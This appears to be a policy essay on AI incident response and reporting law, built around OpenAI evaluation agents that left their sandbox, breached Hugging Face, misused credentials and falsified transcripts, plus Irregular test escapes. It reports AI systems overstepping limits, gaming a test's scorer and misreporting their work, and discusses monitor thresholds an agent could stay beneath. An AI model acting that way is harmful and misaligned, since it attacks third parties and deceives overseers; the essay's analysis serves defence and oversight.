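OpenAI already had formal response plans before July 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it describes plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations, including protocols for AI safety incidents. Yet on 27 June its on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. Thresholds help little when an event doesn't resemble anything they describe, and OpenAI now concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit its safety or security categories.

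OpenAI's August plan adds a protocol for misaligned models. The company is developing severity levels, each with a set response, for behaviour such as trying to get round a boundary, coordinating with other agents without permission, or circumventing another organisation's security. It has also promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve restoration. It has not yet said who will make these decisions.

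OpenAI has the most concrete rule, which covers alerts from software that monitors models' written reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they no longer have to prove danger first.

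If staff can dismiss an alert as a false positive once they know which test produced it, the new rule might not have stopped the June run either. Before dismissing an alert, they also need to confirm that the agents stayed within the limits of the test.

On 19 July, a half-hour limit would have expired about five hours before OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym. But that alert came from a cybersecurity monitoring tool that had flagged unusual identity-related requests, and responders did not yet know which test to pause. OpenAI is therefore building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of task, agent or workload. It is also working on automatic termination when nobody answers a page.

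OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company reconstructed this itself, after it knew what to look for. The claim also concerns only detection, and in June an alert did reach people who could have acted.

### The case against automatic triggers

Automatic triggers also stop harmless work. Suppose a laboratory runs 5,000 tests a day, one of which crosses a boundary and would cause harm, and a monitor pauses 90% of harmful tests and 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will pause about 50 harmless tests and 0.9 harmful ones a day. If each needless pause costs $2,000 and stopping a harmful test prevents $1 million in damage, the laboratory spends $100,000 a day to prevent $900,000 in damage. If every alert instead shut down a customer service at a cost of $200,000, the false alarms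 would cost $10 million a day. False alarms are therefore a strong objection to shutting down important services automatically, but a weak objection to pausing single tests automatically.

Frequent false alarms also do less visible harm, because staff who restart 50 harmless tests a day will get used to restarting them without checking them. Requiring a written reason for each restart helps, as does reviewing a sample of the reasons every week.

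Intruders can exploit automatic triggers too. Someone who learns that a burst of failed logins suspends a service can keep it suspended with little effort, or set off one shutdown to distract responders from something else. A capable agent that discovers the trigger might keep its activity just below the threshold. Limiting the automatic action to the agent or task that produced the evidence reduces what an intruder gains by provoking it. A person should decide on anything wider, and repeated automatic pauses should be a reason to call that person.

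Some automatic triggers are still justified. The agents at Hugging Face spread within hours, over a weekend. A small automatic pause limits the damage while people wake up and join a call.

### What starts the clock

Reporting laws rarely require an organisation to know who caused an incident, but they differ in how sure it must be that one has happened.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
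|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A determination that such an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of a serious incident, with at least a reasonable likelihood that the AI system caused it | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | Applies since 2 August 2026, but the main high-risk requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
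| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice, then a final report within a month | Applies through national laws, which some countries adopted late |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours to the authority, where feasible | In force since 2018 |
| US securities rules for listed companies | A finding that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Four business days | In force since December 2023 |
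| CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Binding only once CISA's final rule takes effect, which CISA had planned for 2026 |

NIS2 makes the most allowance for uncertainty. In the first warning, the organisation must indicate whether it suspects a malicious act, so it can report a suspicion without waiting to confirm it. Under the GDPR, European regulators treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation first but expect it to start promptly.

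If a reporting deadline depends on when a company reaches its own conclusion, the company can delay the deadline by investigating slowly. The US securities rules counter this by requiring companies to judge materiality without unreasonable delay. The RAISE Act goes further, according to the text reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, because its 72 hours can also start when a developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company that has such facts can't postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. SB 53 has no equivalent and refers only to "discovering" an incident.

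Most of these rules let organisations file before they know all the facts. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers may amend a report when they learn more. The GDPR lets organisations supply information in phases, the AI Act allows an incomplete first report, and listed companies can amend their filings.

### Why the July intrusion fell outside California's law

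SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are interference with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

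Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told California legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. His office added that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But that exclusion appears only in the fourth category, on deception, and covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym measured hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Reviewers later found that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, so someone could argue that the fourth category applied. They would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, so Snow's answer may well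 be right, but the fact that the agents were taking a test doesn't settle the question.

New York's law would not have changed much. The law firm Davis Polk finds that its reporting criteria match California's except for a shorter deadline. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked California in August to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The July intrusion closely fits that description, but a duty to monitor would help the victims only if developers also had to tell them.

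Europe has a similar gap. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromise does not trigger Article 73 unless it leads to harm. They consider the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI more detailed. It covers the most capable models and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office.

### One ambiguous incident under seven rules

Suppose the company with the file-sending agent develops frontier models, has shares listed in New York and sells cloud services in the EU. At 9 a.m. on a Monday in December 2026, a monitor shows the transfers, and staff block the address. At this point the company has only a suspicion, so probably no reporting deadline has started to run.

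At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the team finds that the files contained the names and bank details of 3,000 European customers. It still can't tell whether a fault, the model, an intruder or an insider was responsible. The GDPR also counts accidental disclosure as a breach, so the company must notify the data protection authority by 2 p.m. on Friday whatever the cause. It should also warn the customers without undue delay, because the exposed bank details put them at high risk.

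If the leak could cause considerable damage, it also counts as a significant incident under NIS2. The company must then send the first warning by 2 p.m. on Wednesday and the fuller notice by 2 p.m. on Friday. In the warning, it can say that it suspects a malicious act but has not confirmed one.

The following Monday a large customer cancels its contract, and executives conclude that the incident is material. The company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by Friday. If the incident was already material on Tuesday because of the leaked bank details, the company would find it hard to defend waiting for a cancellation.

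SB 53 probably doesn't require a report, because nobody has died or been injured and the damage is far below $1 billion. If the company later finds in its logs that the model disguised the transfers to evade monitoring, its lawyers should look again at the category on deception. From January they would have to consider the same question under the RAISE Act, which allows 72 hours to report instead of SB 53's 15 days. Article 73 is unlikely to apply, since an agent that compiles internal reports is not normally a high-risk system. CIRCIA would apply only if the company were a covered operator of critical infrastructure and CISA's rule had taken effect.

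A team would miss both European deadlines if it waited two weeks to establish the cause. It can instead report on time and correct the report if it later discovers that the address belonged to the company's own archive. European data protection regulators do not penalise organisations for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

### Writing a notice before the facts are settled

Readers of a notice need to know what happened, what is still uncertain, what they should do and when they will hear more. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July covered the first three.

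| What readers need | Hugging Face's notice of 16 July | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| What is known | An intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials | Agents had also downloaded four private code repositories |
| What is not known | Whether the intrusion affected partner or customer data, and which model was behind it | Agents opened five customer datasets and some operational records; the models were OpenAI's |
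| What to do now | Replace access tokens and review recent account activity | The advice still made sense |
| When to expect more | No date, only a promise to contact affected parties | A detailed timeline followed after 11 days |

Dubach thinks the first notice had the right level of certainty, and for the most part it did. Hugging Face did not claim that customers were safe while it was still checking. According to the statement that Schneier quotes, it later found that, apart from the five datasets, the agents had read only operational data tied to search queries. Because the first notice had left the question open, this finding answered it without contradicting the notice.

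Hugging Face also distinguished between its public models and datasets, where it had "found no evidence of tampering", and its container images and published packages, which it had "verified clean". OpenAI later reported that agents had altered a private code repository on 13 July and proposed the change for inclusion, although nobody merged or released it. The published packages could therefore be clean even though an intruder had been able to change source code. Dubach makes the general point that an intruder may have had write access even if no unauthorised package was shipped.

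The advice to replace tokens was useful because it didn't depend on the unanswered questions. Replacing a token takes a customer a few minutes, while a stolen one could expose private work. The main weakness was that the notice gave no date for the next update. A customer who doesn't know when to expect news may take silence to mean that the investigation found nothing. One reader asked in the comments how to receive future notices.

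The company with the file-sending agent could write this on Tuesday evening:

> On Monday we found that one of our AI agents had sent customer files to an outside address. We have blocked the address. The files include the names and bank details of about 3,000 customers. We do not yet know whether a fault or a deliberate act caused this, and we have checked only transfers made since 1 December. If we have written to you directly, please tell your bank and check your account for unfamiliar payments. We will post an update here by 5 p.m. on Friday, even if we have nothing new to report.

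The sentence about 1 December gives the limit of the search, so finding an earlier transfer would add to the account and not contradict it. If an insider may be involved, the investigating group should copy the logs before the notice goes out.

An organisation correcting an earlier statement should identify that statement, say what replaces it and tell readers whether they need to do anything differently. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, a week after first naming its models, OpenAI disclosed that they had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The models had used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI did not name the services but promised to notify their owners directly. This protected the owners'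 privacy, but other customers of those services could not tell whether they had reason to check their own accounts.

### Sharing with governments and other defenders

Public notices are a poor way to share technical evidence because the intruder can read them too. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, describes how an organisation can instead voluntarily give the agency details in private, such as how it detected an incident, which AI systems were affected and what it has done so far. The organisation marks how widely recipients may share each item, and CISA can combine the report with others and warn likely targets.

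The playbook grew out of two table-top exercises in 2024. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia in June. Scale AI, which supplies training data, hosted the second in San Francisco in September, using a scenario set in financial services. About 150 specialists from government and industry contributed. The exercises helped CISA learn what companies were willing to share and what stopped them, but did not measure whether sharing led to faster or better decisions.

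The playbook relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyber threats. Congress let that law lapse for several weeks in late 2025 and then extended it only temporarily, so a company's lawyers should confirm in advance that the protection still applies.

California also has a confidential channel. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the SB 53 portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so a victim need not wait for the developer to report one. It is less clear what happens to these reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, still lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the design choices California has to make.

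Most reporting forms would also omit much of what an investigator needs to know about an agent. Pustozerova and colleagues proposed a fuller list of fields with input from 23 experts. It includes what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it could use and which it did use, whose identity it used for each action, and how much autonomy it had by design and in practice. For the file-sending agent, those fields would show whether a person approved the transfers and whose permissions the agent used. The list is preliminary, and the experts did not settle which fields should be compulsory.

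An attacker might cause an incident to force the victim to disclose confidential information in a detailed report. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence an organisation keeps from the part it discloses, and favour broad categories over free text in standardised reports. This protects secrets, but it would work badly for a new kind of incident. For example, no existing category would have fitted agents that attacked another company to fool a test's scorer. A reasonable compromise would be to give investigators a short confidential narrative and publish only the categories.

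### When a supplier will not say who else is affected

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that models had compromised real systems during tests involving Irregular, the security company that co-led the *AI Security Priorities* agenda. The models could reach the internet when they should have been confined to a test environment. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In OpenAI's case, a model attacked a real website that had the same name as the intended target.

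Irregular attributed all three companies' cases to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". When asked whether other clients had been affected, a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether this meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents.

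Irregular may have had good reasons for some of this. Contracts often forbid a supplier to name its clients, and a supplier can't give a firm "no" until its investigation is finished. Irregular may also have told its clients more than it told a reporter. But a shared fault makes it considerably more likely that other users of the same environment were affected. The organisations those users' models might have attacked have no contract with Irregular and may not know to check for signs of an attack.

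A supplier can reduce this doubt without naming anyone by stating how many clients used the faulty environment, between which dates, whether it has contacted all of them, and how many have finished checking their logs. Clients can also require in their contracts that the supplier warn them within 24 hours of finding a fault that could affect them, even if it has not yet confirmed any harm.
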